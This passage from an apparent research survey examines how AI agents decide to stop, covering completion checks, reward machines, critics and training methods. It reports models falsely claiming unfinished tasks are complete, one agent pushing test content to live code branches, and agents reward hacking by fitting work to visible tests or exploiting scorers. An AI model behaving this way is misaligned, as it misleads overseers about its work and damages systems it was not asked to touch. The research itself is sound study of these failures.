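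The trend across the four models should also be read cautiously. GPT-4.1's figure for completion is based on only 36 messages, and the mix of hand-offs and unconfirmed repairs varied between models, as did the amount of reasoning before each reply. Claude Opus 5's figure fell from 94.7% mid-task to 63.6% after completion, a pattern like GPT-6 Astra's, but it was 98.8% at the end of the scripted tasks that the researchers tried next.

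### Scripted tests of progress reports

In ordinary conversations, the researchers couldn't choose when a report would be due, so they wrote 12 scenarios about scheduling and customer support, with the agent's earlier turns already filled in. In one, the agent has moved a meeting but hasn't yet told the participants. The model then writes the next turn, and a program compares its tag with the known stage.

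In the main test, seven models gave the right report between 0% and 34.5% of the time after one step of the task was done, and between 54.4% and 97.9% of the time when the whole task was done. Most of the mid-task failures were missing reports, or tool calls where a report was due, rather than wrong tags. A model that calls the next tool may have tracked its progress correctly, so these failures show that the reports are unreliable more than that the models misjudged their progress.

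Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap by stating the true stage in the prompt, adding a reminder at the end, and turning on reasoning. None of these methods closed it in general. The overall gain from the reminder was at most 9.3 percentage points in any model, while most models had gaps of 29 to 89 points.

In another experiment, when one step of a task remained, researchers removed the tool needed for that step and added a note that another system would handle it. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the step had still not been done. Some of these reports may have meant only that the model had nothing left to do. When a follow-up varied the two changes separately, each made false reports more common.

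When models had wrongly reported completion, asking them directly which stage the task had reached didn't correct the mistake. In all 820 answers, the models repeated that the task was complete. Even when the researchers first deleted the earlier tag from the conversation, no model was right more than 0.6% of the time. A direct question worked well only when the model had left out its tag while still gathering information. In those cases, 98.12% of answers were right.

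The scenarios also included a turn in which the customer said thanks after the agent had already reported completion, so no further report was due. Seven of nine models repeated the completion tag in 90% to 100% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 79.9% and GPT-4.1-mini in 63.3%. The usual reply was a polite line followed by the tag.

This is a mild form of over-generation, since the models repeated a report and not the work. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a tag on any reply "based on a tool result", which could reasonably include a reply to the customer's thanks. But a repeated completion signal could cause the program that reads the tags to trigger the same follow-up action twice.

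Finally, the researchers tested eight models on scripted tasks with two ways of ending a run. When the program relied on the tags and ended the run if one was missing, the agents completed 40.8% of tasks. A missing tag stopped 22.7% of runs, while a false claim of completion stopped only 1.6%. When the program instead handed control back to the user after any message without a tool call, the agents completed 53.8% of tasks. But 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent sent a message when it should have acted and the user had nothing to add. Those agents stopped early because the program treated an ordinary message as the end of their turn, even though they hadn't claimed to be finished.

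### Action beyond the request

An agent can exceed the scope of a task without failing to stop. For example, an agent asked to delete one temporary file might delete the whole folder with a single command and then end the run. An agent that reruns the same passing test 20 times has failed to stop but stayed within its task. The two failures overlap when an agent finishes the requested work and then changes things nobody asked it to touch. A report of an agent entering a system outside its task is therefore evidence of a failure to stop only if the task was already done.

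*AgentAbstain* (2026) measures a related ability, knowing when not to act. In each of its 263 pairs of tasks, the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other, for example because it lacks the right tools or the evidence conflicts. Across 17 models, accuracy averaged 21 percentage points higher on the tasks that called for action. The share of tasks that all 17 models solved was 36% when the agent should act and 9% when it should hold back.

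Models did best when they lacked the necessary tools, getting both versions right in 67% of pairs, and worst when they met conflicting evidence during the run, getting both right in 28%. An agent without a tool soon finds that it can't proceed, but one with conflicting evidence can pick a side and carry on. Most of the cases in *AgentAbstain* test whether an agent knows when not to start, although the paper describes the weakness as one in knowing when to stop. An agent could therefore do well on them and still keep working after it had succeeded.

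There is some evidence that agents can keep working after a task is done. Wang and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues on embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated world. These agents kept acting after they had met a hidden goal, when they should have reported that they were done. In that setting the excess action is a failure to recognise completion, and the agent need not have had any goal beyond the task.

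### What ties these failures to reward

Showing that reinforcement learning makes agents run on or stop early requires counting those failures in the same model before and after training. Gandhi and colleagues report success rates for both stages, but they report loops and early endings only for the trained agent, so their results don't show whether training made either failure more common. The model might well have looped before reinforcement learning, because it had learned from a stronger model's runs, and the distilled reasoning models studied by Pipis and colleagues also looped.

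Suvarna and colleagues tested both Tmax-9B and the model it was built on, Qwen3.5-9B, and found broadly the same failures in each. But their study doesn't describe how Tmax-9B was trained, so the comparison can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of anything else its developers did. The four OpenAI models in the progress-report study differ in far more than one stage of training. MAST, *SkillHorizon* and *AgentAbstain* describe how agents behave but don't test what caused the behaviour.

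In *Endless Terminals*, the hidden tests run whether the agent issued "done" or reached a limit. Once the job is complete, the reward therefore stays the same if the agent continues, as it did for the multiplication models, unless further commands break the result. The agent has a reason to stop only where that might happen.

An agent that declares success on unfinished work scores 0, the same as one that runs out of turns, so it gains nothing by stopping early. Yet 38 of the 77 unsolved tasks ended early. The agent more likely misjudged its own work than responded to an incentive to stop.

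Researchers could also use the hidden tests to settle the question of over-generation. If they ran the tests after every turn instead of only at the end, they would find the turn at which each task was first complete and could count the commands that followed. Comparing these counts before and after training, with the same program and turn limit, would show whether reinforcement learning had made the model issue more or fewer commands after completing a task.

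Reward could also contribute to loops through the way the training loss is averaged. Gandhi and colleagues average it over each sequence. If that means dividing by the number of tokens the agent wrote, their setup has the same length bias as GRPO and only weakly discourages each command in a long failed loop.

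## Completion checks set outside the model

A program that runs an agent can end the run when the model claims to be finished, or it can test the work first. A test gives better evidence than the model's claim, but someone has to define finished work. Training the model to pass the test also makes a pass weaker evidence that the work is done.

### What ends a run

Wang and colleagues, who found that agents report their progress unreliably, also surveyed 17 agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents). In 13, a signal from the model normally ends the run. In three, the program's own logic ends it. The documentation for the last one, CrewAI, gives a cap on iterations but no rule for a normal ending. The researchers chose the frameworks to cover the field, not at random, so the count doesn't estimate how common each rule is in general.

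Six of the 13 stop when the model replies without calling a tool. Three wait for a dedicated "done" call, and two look for a set phrase in the model's text, such as CAMEL_TASK_DONE. The documentation for the other two doesn't specify the signal.

| What ends the run | Example | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK | The model wrote a reply and requested no tool | Whether the reply is an answer, a question or a progress report |
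| A "done" call or phrase | The final_answer tool in smolagents | The model declared the task complete | Whether the declaration is true |
| A test on the environment's state | A program looks up an event in a calendar | The tested property held at that moment | Everything the test omits |
| A second model's verdict | A critic reviews the agent's files | Another model judged the work complete | Whether both models made the same mistake |
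| A hard limit | Semantic Kernel's default of five iterations | The agent used up its allowance | Whether the task is done |

The program's own logic doesn't always test the work either. LlamaIndex, for example, ends a workflow when one of its steps returns a "stop event". A stop event shows that the developer's code reached a certain line, which is good evidence of completion only if the code checked the work first.

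Wang and colleagues also read the source code of five programs that run agents in finished products. Pipecat and LiveKit, which run voice agents, don't call the model again after a tool returns nothing, so the way a tool is written can end the agent's turn. OpenHands, which runs coding agents, records a text reply without a tool call as "finished", a status that its own code defines as having completed the task. It has a separate "stuck" status, but it can still record an agent that falls silent halfway through as finished.

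A program that checks the work only after the model reports that it is done can catch a model that stopped too early, but it can't shorten a run that continues past completion. To do that, the program has to check as the model works and end the run once the check passes, as *Babbling Suppression* does with code.

### An automaton for a two-step task

The simplest formal definition of completion is a goal state, such as a calendar that shows a meeting on Friday at 14:00. A goal state isn't enough when the order of events matters, or when the environment keeps no record of an earlier step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a small automaton that keeps this record and supplies the reward.

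A reward machine has a finite set of states, including a starting state and usually some terminal states. A labelling function lists the relevant events at each step in the environment. The machine then moves to a new state and gives a reward according to fixed rules. In one example, an agent must carry coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. Picking up the coffee moves the machine to its second state. Reaching the office from there ends the episode with a reward of 1, while stepping on a decoration ends it with no reward.

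This definition treats success and breakage alike as terminal states. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) uses a version with an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure, so a program can distinguish them by reading the machine's final state.

One of Wang and colleagues' scripted tasks was to move a meeting to Friday at 14:00 and then notify all participants. A reward machine for this task could have four states: Not moved, Moved, Accepted and Rejected.

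| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moved | The calendar shows the meeting on Friday at 14:00 | Moved | 0 |
| Not moved | A notice goes out | Rejected | 0 |
| Moved | Every participant has a notice with the new time | Accepted | 1 |
| Moved | The meeting leaves the Friday slot | Not moved | 0 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged. If the agent moves the meeting and then declares the task complete, the machine is still in Moved, so the program can keep the run going and tell the agent what is missing. Once the notices have gone out, the machine reaches Accepted. The program can then end the run without waiting for the agent, and a second round of notices would earn no reward.

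The designer still has to decide which mistakes are final and which steps earn a reward. This machine treats an early notice as an unrecoverable failure, but another designer might let the agent send a correction. An extra reward of 0.1 for reaching Moved would bring back the bicycle problem, because the agent could collect it repeatedly by shifting the meeting back and forth. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a way to derive shaping rewards from the machine automatically.

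A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't count without limit and can't express every rule. Even a fixed number of items can require many states. To track notices to 12 participants separately, the machine would need 4,096 states, one for each combination of participants who have received a notice. The machine above avoids this by leaving the record-keeping to the labelling function, which outputs a single event once everyone has a notice.

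The check is therefore only as reliable as the labelling function. If that function counts a notice as delivered when the mail program accepts it, the machine will accept the task as complete even if a message bounces. Even if the function wrongly reports the final event in only 1% of steps, an agent that spends 100 steps in Moved has a 63% chance of a false acceptance. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses such unreliable labels.

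### Success classifiers

Writing a labelling function for a robot is harder, because the program has to recognise from camera images that, for example, a peg is in its hole. Engineers often train a success classifier instead. *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots assembly tasks, uses a separate classifier for each of four tasks. It gives a reward of 1 when the classifier's score is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.85 can't be read as an 85% chance of success unless someone has checked the scores against real outcomes.

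A success classifier can err by ending runs too early or by letting them continue after the task is done. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) found that false reports of success damage learning much more than missed successes do. A robot that misses some rewards can still learn from the others, whereas a false reward teaches it to do the wrong thing. This supports setting a high threshold for reporting success during training, but a robot that keeps that threshold in use may continue working on a finished task until it reaches a limit.

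A robot can also learn to exploit the classifier. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that training can lead a robot to unfamiliar states that the classifier mistakes for success. To correct this, a person labels a modest number of the states the robot reaches. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, describes a method called VICE, which adds every state the robot visits to the classifier's training data as an example of failure.

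VICE could make the classifier less useful for deciding when to stop. Once the robot succeeds often, VICE also adds its successes to the training data labelled as failures. If they appear equally often under both labels, the classifier scores them at 0.5, like GAIL's discriminator. That score may still be higher than the scores for other states, so it can guide training, but a program that requires a score of 0.85 would never register success.

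### Gates and critics

For tasks on a computer, the program can often inspect the result directly. *VReAct* (2026) distinguishes gates from judges. A gate is ordinary program logic, such as a compiler or a set of tests, while a judge is a model that answers one question no gate can settle. A gate gives the same result every time, but it passes any fault its rule doesn't cover.

*Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes mathematics in a form a computer can check. The program that runs the agent combines several of these signals. For most tasks, when the model stops calling tools, the program first requires the latest version of the file to compile. Any edit cancels the previous compiler result, so the agent can't finish using a result from an older version. The program then runs a check for that type of task, and if the task was to create a new file, a model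 also judges whether the file meets the goal. A failed check sends the agent back to work with feedback, but the run ends as a failure after three replies in a row without a tool call or a successful check.

Some limit of this kind is necessary because the agent may be unable to fix the problem that caused a refusal. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used gates to block actions that broke a company's policy. On one task, the agent kept retrying after the gate blocked it, and it failed in all five attempts at the task. Without a hard limit, a completion check can cause over-generation.

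Checks by a second model can miss most errors. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested a completion check on 108 long desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. When the main agent called "finish", a fresh agent received only the original instructions and access to the computer, not the main agent's account of its work. It inspected the saved files and could send the task back up to three times. In one case, it found that only eight of 14 events had reached the calendar, although a complete copy was in the downloads folder.

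| Gate's final verdict | Result fully correct | Result imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Reject | 1 | 8 |

Only 29% of the tasks that finally passed the gate were fully correct, compared with 28% of all the tasks that reached it, so a final pass was almost no evidence of a correct result. The gate mostly caught missing, unsaved or misplaced work. When the main agent had misread the instructions or worked out a wrong value, the checking agent tended to repeat the mistake because it interpreted the same sources in the same way. The gate may still have helped by sending work back. The success rate was 26.9% with the gate and 23.1% without it, a difference of only four tasks.

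*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of prompting or forcing agents to check their work, using seven coding models. Some designs rejected the agent's attempt to finish and told it to keep working. Others gave the work to a separate, cheaper model, which ran its own checks and returned its findings. The table gives the average gains in percentage points on selected tasks from the benchmarks Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, and the cost as a multiple of running the agent alone.

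| Design | Terminal-Bench gain | Cost | SWE-bench gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the attempt to finish | 2.1–6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | 4.1–6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Separate critic | 5.9–9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | 3.9–6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

If a program rejects an agent's attempt to finish regardless of the state of the work, its rejection doesn't show whether the task is done. It still helped on average because agents often stop too early, but an agent told to look again can also damage finished work. In one run, a request to recheck led Kimi-K2.7-Code to push test content to the live branches of a code repository and leave it there, so it failed a task that the baseline run passed.

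The critic was more useful because it could find specific faults. One agent wrote a search pattern for log files and declared it finished, but the critic showed that the pattern missed dates that came before the IP address. The gains may not be the same size on the full benchmarks, because the researchers chose tasks partly by how often models solved them. The low cost depends on the critic being cheaper to run than most of the agents it checked.

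### Evidence-carrying termination

A judge can find an answer plausible without knowing which observation supports it. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes evidence-carrying termination (ECT), a four-part method that requires the agent to support each part of its final answer with a record of what its tools returned.

The contract lists the values the answer must contain, which people, places or dates those values must cover, and which calculations the agent may use. Somebody writes it before the run, and the agent can't change it. The ledger holds a receipt for each tool call that records the value returned, its source, and whether the call succeeded. The certificate is the agent's proposed answer, with the receipts and calculation behind each value. The verifier is a program that compares the certificate with the contract and the ledger, and returns "complete" or "continue".

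Suppose the task is to report two shops' total sales for March. The contract requires one number, made by adding one receipt for each shop, both dated March. The agent finds sales of 1,200 and 800, and submits a certificate that claims a total of 2,000 and cites both receipts. The verifier works through the following checks:

1. The certificate belongs to this task and this ledger. Short codes computed from their contents would no longer match if either had changed.
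2. The certificate contains every required value and no forbidden extras.
3. Each cited receipt exists and comes from a successful call.
4. The receipts cover the right shops and month.
5. The contract allows the calculation.
6. Repeating the calculation gives the claimed value.

The fourth check fails if the second receipt is for April, and the last check fails if the agent claims 2,100. In either case the verifier returns "continue" with a code for the reason, and the agent can try again.

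Liu first tested ECT on 288 fixed records, covering eight deliberate faults in each of 36 synthetic tasks. The faults included a missing value and a receipt for the wrong date, and none of the records justified stopping. ECT allowed none of them to end as complete. The main comparison, which was the core of an existing program for deciding when agents may stop, allowed 252.

These figures overstate ECT's advantage. The faults closely matched the verifier's checks, so a score of 0 shows mainly that the checks worked as designed. The comparison program used fixed shortcuts on these records instead of a model. It accepted seven of the eight faults on every task, as did a rule that relied only on the agent's claim to be done. A model that read the whole record did much better, with 56 unsafe completions, but it did not stop on 18 of 36 records where the work was complete.

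The second study used live runs, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash could call synthetic tools and continue working. The main analysis covered 22 tasks, each run three times from a point where the work was complete and three times from a point where it was unfinished but recoverable. The comparison here was the full version of the existing program, which also tries once to recover when an agent is stuck.

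| Result | ECT | Existing program | Model reading the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early on unfinished work | 0 of 66 | 40 of 66 | 18 of 66 |
| Failed to stop when already complete | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 21 of 66 |
| Completed with support, all runs | 97 of 132 | 92 of 132 | 64 of 132 |
| Average decision turns | 1.99 | 1.09 | 2.34 |

ECT prevented early stops much more often than it completed the task. Both ECT and the existing program stopped correctly on all 66 runs where the task was already complete at the start. By subtraction, ECT completed 31 of the 66 unfinished runs and the existing program completed 26. The other 35 ECT runs ended without a supported answer, which is safer than falsely claiming success but leaves the task unfinished.

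ECT averaged 0.9 more turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the existing program, and cost about a quarter of a US cent more. The extra cost was small on these short tasks, where an agent had at most four decisions and three further tool calls.

The studies used generated data, six types of question and one model, and Liu reports no independent reproduction. The faults were also equally common by design, so the results don't show how many early stops ECT would prevent in ordinary use.

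A more basic limit is that ECT depends on a correct contract. If the contract for the meeting task omits the notices, the verifier will certify a run in which nobody was told about the change. The software that turns tool results into receipts could also record false ones. ECT suits questions whose required values someone can list in advance, but it would be hard to write a contract for an open-ended essay.

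### A guaranteed end

A program can guarantee that a run will end without knowing anything about the task. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, studied a loop in which one model writes an answer, another criticises it and the first revises it. After each round from the second on, the program considers four reasons to stop, in this order:

1. The critic approves the answer.
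2. The meaning of the answer has hardly changed in two successive revisions, as measured by the distance between numerical representations of the drafts.
3. A judge's score for the answer has stopped rising.
4. The loop has reached its maximum number of rounds.

Shrivastava proves that the loop always ends within the maximum number of rounds. The proof depends only on the round counter rising by one each time and on nothing being able to switch off the last rule, so it holds even if every draft is wrong.

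The other rules don't show that the answer is right either. An answer can stop changing because the writer keeps repeating the same mistake. On 60 questions that required combining facts from several documents, token use varied widely between the rules. Token use and quality are relative to a loop that always ran six rounds, and the quality score runs from 0 to 1.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Change in quality |
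|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's approval | 6.0 | No change | 0 |
| Answer stops changing | 3.92 | 38% fewer | −0.004 |
| All four rules | 2.40 | 129% more | −0.004 |
| One draft, no revision | 1.0 | 86% fewer | +0.030 |

The critic never ended a run early. Using all four rules gave the fewest rounds of revision but more than doubled the token use, because the program consulted the judge in every round. Keeping the first draft used the fewest tokens, and that draft scored at least as well as the revised answers. For these questions, the revision loop seems to have been over-generation from the start, and a better stopping rule could avoid only part of the waste.

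Choosing the highest-scoring draft for each question would have raised quality by 0.115, which Shrivastava takes as evidence that better stopping points exist. Part of this gain probably comes from noise in the scores, which a small model assigned. The highest of several noisy scores would exceed their average even if all the drafts were equally good.

### When the check becomes the reward

A completion check can become less reliable once developers use it as a reward proxy to train the model. Before then, the model's mistakes have no particular connection to the check's weaknesses. Training reinforces whatever passes the check, including ways of passing without doing the task.

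Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model faces hard tasks. In 99% of attempts it tries to do the task, and it succeeds in 10% of those. In the other 1% it uses a shortcut that always passes the check without doing the task. At first, about 91% of passes are genuine. If developers keep the same check and repeatedly train the model on the attempts that pass, as in the STaR method described earlier, the odds of a shortcut grow tenfold each round. After three rounds, the model uses the shortcut about 91% of the time, and roughly 99% of its passes come from the shortcut.

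On easy tasks, where honest attempts always pass, the same training gives the shortcut no advantage. This fits one finding in *SpecBench* (2026), which gives coding agents visible tests of single features and then runs hidden tests that combine those features. Agents passed the visible tests fairly uniformly, but the gap between their visible and hidden scores grew with task complexity.

Other research has found agents tailoring their work to a check. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) documents coding agents that fitted their programs to the visible tests or considered the grading process when choosing a final change. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) cites reports of leading models exploiting flaws in their evaluation systems. It adds deliberate weaknesses to 89 command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent exploits one.

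*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a failed hidden test doesn't show that an agent took a shortcut. The agent may have written an honest solution with a bug that the visible tests missed. The work is unfinished either way, so the difference matters little when deciding whether to stop. It does matter when developers choose a remedy, because more thorough visible tests could help an honest agent find its bug but might only give an agent that takes shortcuts more tests to fit.

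Developers can also run the evaluation where the agent can't reach it. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), each task has two scorers. The agent can read the first and, in some conditions, edit it. The second runs in an isolated environment and recomputes the result on data the agent never sees, so changes to the first scorer don't affect it.

A test can become a training target even if the agent can't see it. In *Endless Terminals*, the tests were hidden from the agent, but their results determined its reward, so training could still have reinforced any behaviour that passed them. To measure how far training has weakened a check, developers need a second evaluation that they don't use for training or for choosing between versions of the model.

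Checking the final state of the environment catches an agent that claims to have moved a meeting when it hasn't. But unless the check also covers other appointments, it would pass an agent that deletes one to free the Friday slot, then moves the meeting and notifies everyone.

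## Training and decoding methods for stopping

Without a completion check, the decision to stop depends on the model's own judgement or on signals the surrounding program can read while the model works. Developers have tried to improve both, but it is hard to tell whether a method has taught a model to recognise finished work or has only made its output shorter, because cutting responses at arbitrary points also saves tokens.

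### The value of one more step

Suppose an agent that stops after step t has a chance Sₜ of being right, and each further step costs c. Let Vₜ be the most it can expect to gain from that point on. Then

Vₜ = max(Sₜ, E[Vₜ₊₁] − c),

where E[Vₜ₊₁] is the expected value of having taken one more step. The agent should stop when Sₜ is at least as large as the other term.

The agent has to look beyond the next step when deciding whether to stop. Suppose its chance of being right is 0.4 now, 0.4 after one more step and 0.9 after two, and each step subtracts 0.1 from its score. Its expected score is then 0.4 if it stops now, 0.3 after one step and 0.7 after two. An agent that looks only one step ahead would stop and miss the higher score. The agent therefore needs to estimate what further work would produce, as well as judge its current answer.

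Researchers built learned stopping into AI systems long before language models became widespread. In the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999, an agent chooses among courses of action that last several steps, such as walking to a door. Each has a termination function, which gives the probability of ending it in each state. Adaptive computation time, which Graves proposed in 2016, lets a neural network learn how many times to process an input. The network produces a halting probability on each pass and stops once the probabilities add up to almost 1. Training penalises extra passes.

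### Penalties on length

The simplest training methods subtract a penalty for each token. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the penalty is 0.0002 per token, a right answer of 6,000 tokens scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. A wrong answer of 500 tokens scores −0.1, so training favours the wrong answer. This happens whenever the penalty on the right answer's extra tokens exceeds the reward for being right.

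Yang and colleagues describe several other ways to control length during training. DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, penalises only responses that come close to the maximum length. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If M is the maximum and C is the width of the penalty zone below it, a response of n tokens also receives

- 0 if n ≤ M − C
- (M − C − n) / C if M − C < n ≤ M
- −1 if n > M.

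A right answer at the maximum length still earns 0, which is better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. If the basic rewards were 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1, both answers would earn 0.

Length Controlled Policy Optimization (LCPO) puts a target length n* in the prompt. Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One version gives a reward of

R − α × |n* − n|,

with α set at 0.0003. A right answer that misses its target by 4,000 tokens scores −0.2, which is worse than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length. A second version multiplies instead:

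R × clip(α(n* − n) + 0.5, 0, 1),

where clip replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. A wrong answer then always earns 0, and a right answer can't earn less.

ThinkPrune gives no reward to any response longer than a cap, and lowers the cap with each round of training. LEASH strengthens its penalty when responses exceed the target length and weakens it when they are shorter.

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a brevity bonus given only to correct answers. The shortest correct answer in a GRPO group gets a bonus of 0.2, and a correct answer twice as long gets 0.1.

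The table compares a short wrong answer with a long right one. The settings are invented: DAPO has a maximum of 8,000 tokens and a penalty zone of 4,000, LCPO has a target of 1,000, ThinkPrune has a cap of 4,000, and the shortest right answer used for the bonus is 3,000.

| Design | Wrong answer, 500 tokens | Right answer, 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.0002 per token | −0.10 | −0.20 |
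| LCPO, subtracting | −0.15 | −0.50 |
| LCPO, multiplying | 0 | 0 |
| ThinkPrune | 0 | 0 |
| DAPO | −1 | 0.5 |
| Brevity bonus | 0 | 1.1 |

Multiplying and capping prevent the wrong answer from scoring higher than the right one, but at these settings the right answer earns no reward either. If a problem needs more tokens than the cap allows, every response to it earns 0, so GRPO gets no training signal from it.

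Even a reward that always ranks correct responses above wrong ones can favour stopping early, because the model must stop or continue while the correctness of its answer is still uncertain. Under the brevity bonus, a correct short response can receive a reward of up to 1.2, and a very long one little more than 1. The short response has the higher expected reward if it is correct at least 83% as often as the long one. This may explain why accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 60.5% before training to 58.5% with the bonus, while plain GRPO raised it to 61.8%. Across four sets of maths problems, however, average accuracy was almost the same with the bonus (56.88%) as with plain GRPO (56.95%).

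None of these designs ties the reward to when the model finished the task. With the DAPO and ThinkPrune settings in the table, a response that reaches the right answer at 500 tokens and continues to 3,900 gets the same reward as one that stops at 500. LCPO trains the model to match a length given in the prompt, so whoever writes the prompt decides when the model should stop, and a target that is too low cuts off necessary work.

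### Credit for part of a response

Other methods change GRPO's practice of giving every token in a response the same credit. DASH, the main method that Lee and colleagues propose, divides a response at each point where the model commits to an answer. If A is the response's GRPO advantage, the tokens that lead to a right answer receive

+|A| × d,

and those that lead to a wrong one receive

−|A| × w.

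The weight d is 1 when the model first switches to the right answer and shrinks each time the model confirms that answer. The weight w rises from 1 to a cap of 3 as the model reasons toward a wrong answer.

Suppose the right answer is 15, and a response proposes 12, then 15, then 15 again, and ends with 18. GRPO might give every token a credit of −0.58. If d halves with each confirmation, DASH gives +0.58 to the tokens between 12 and the first 15, and +0.29 to the confirmation. The tokens that lead to 18 get between −0.58 and −1.74. The working before the first proposal gets small positive credit because it helped the model reach the right answer.

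DASH also gives slightly more reward to a response that finds the right answer and then drifts away from it than to one that never finds it. Training without this partial credit lowered average accuracy from 55.65% to 54.6%, while the full method raised it to 57.5%. A model could exploit the partial credit by proposing several answers to increase the chance that one is right.

Combined with Dr. GRPO, DASH raised average accuracy from 58.13% to 59.45%, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. Combined with plain GRPO, it added 0.5 to 4.1 percentage points in three models. DASH teaches a model to keep a correct answer but not to stop once it has one, because confirmations still earn positive credit and the formula has no term for text after the last stated answer. Lee and colleagues found that the trained model reasoned at greater length in its correct responses and resolved about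 twice as many contradictions as the GRPO model, so DASH puts no obvious pressure on a model to stop too early.

*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* directly targets the text after the answer. During training, a verifier finds the first sentence at which it can extract the right answer. The model may still be mid-calculation at that point, so the method adds "Final Answer" and lets the model finish. If the model doesn't end with the same answer, the method tries the next sentence. Once the answers match, the edited response joins the original in the GRPO group.

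An edited correct response scores 1, an original correct response scores 0 and a wrong response scores −1. If all four responses to a question are correct, the model learns nothing from them under plain GRPO. With this scoring, the four edited versions get an advantage of 1 and the four originals get −1, so the model learns to end sooner. If two of the four are wrong and the method can't edit them, it adds unchanged copies of them. The edited responses then get an advantage of 1.51, the correct originals 0.30 and the wrong responses −0.90. A wrong answer can't outscore a correct one, however short it is. The method also doesn't penalise the original for the working it shares with the edited version.

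The table gives average reasoning tokens and accuracy on five sets of maths, science and coding problems.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17,407 / 71.82% | 13,609 / 63.62% | 14,572 / 80.76% |
| GRPO | 16,739 / 71.51% | 13,365 / 63.15% | 13,238 / 78.66% |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 17,051 / 70.47% | 13,030 / 62.58% | 13,710 / 79.12% |
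| Rollout editing | 12,545 / 72.25% | 10,572 / 63.86% | 10,979 / 79.78% |

The length penalty saved few tokens, and two of the three models produced more tokens with it than with plain GRPO. Rollout editing cut token use by 22% to 28%. On a selection of AIME problems, most of that reduction came after the right answer first appeared. Accuracy held steady in the two smaller models, which suggests some ability to recognise when the task was done, since a model that had learned only to stop at its first answer would have lost accuracy whenever that answer was wrong. The largest model lost one percentage point of accuracy with rollout editing and two with plain GRPO.

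The training used only maths problems, and the savings on coding problems were smaller, at 8% to 17%. The model may therefore have learned to recognise finished maths solutions more than finished work in general.

### Learning from good and bad stopping points

Rollout editing gives the model examples of good endings, but no matched examples of endings that come too early. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, train a model on both. They aim to maximise the expected value of

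Σₜ γᵗ × [1 if the model stops at step t, else 0] × r(x, yₜ),

where r(x, yₜ) is the reward for the answer yₜ that the system would give to problem x at that step. The discount factor γ sets the price of delay. Suppose a medical system has a 60% chance of a correct diagnosis after five questions and an 80% chance after ten. At γ = 0.95, these are worth 0.46 and 0.48, so it should keep asking. At γ = 0.9, they are worth 0.35 and 0.28, so it should stop after five.

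In the medical tests, one model questioned a simulated patient, another decided after each reply whether to stop, and a third gave the diagnosis. To build the training data, the researchers had a model attempt the diagnosis 50 times after each reply. If a single reply raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, they labelled the conversation at that point "stop". GPT-4o then kept replacing the last question until the success rate fell below 30%, and the researchers labelled the altered conversation "continue".

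A patient's reply about a recent tick bite might settle the diagnosis, while a reply about diet at the same point in the conversation would not. Both conversations have the same number of questions, so the model can't tell them apart by counting questions. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation of each decision for the model to learn from.

Changing one step of a maths solution rarely changed the result enough, so the researchers instead used an earlier point in the same solution as the example of when to continue. The two examples in each pair therefore differ in length, which the model could use as a shortcut. In both settings, the labels depend on success rates and not on γ, so the training only approximates the stated objective.

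Liu, Qu and colleagues tested whether each model timed its stops well, rather than just tending to stop early or late, by comparing it with a rule that always stopped after that model's average number of questions. The model trained with CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than its rule. The untrained model and one fine-tuned on randomly chosen stopping points did about as well as their rules. On skin conditions, which weren't the focus of the training data, CaRT's advantage shrank and the other two models did worse than their rules.

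In three example medical conversations, the ordinarily fine-tuned model became more likely to stop as the conversation grew, regardless of what the patient had said. The CaRT model, trained on matched pairs, was most likely to stop when the patient gave the decisive reply. This is more direct evidence that the model recognises completion than a saving in tokens would be, but it comes from only three conversations. On the AIME 2025 maths problems, CaRT achieved higher accuracy with fewer tokens than the untrained and ordinarily fine-tuned models. Further reinforcement learning made the medical conversations longer and didn't improve the maths results.

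A model can still stop too early if an unfamiliar conversation resembles a finished one. The evaluation also excluded conversations in which the chance of a correct diagnosis never reached 10%, so it provides little evidence about what the model does when it never gets the information it needs.

### Falling back when success is unlikely

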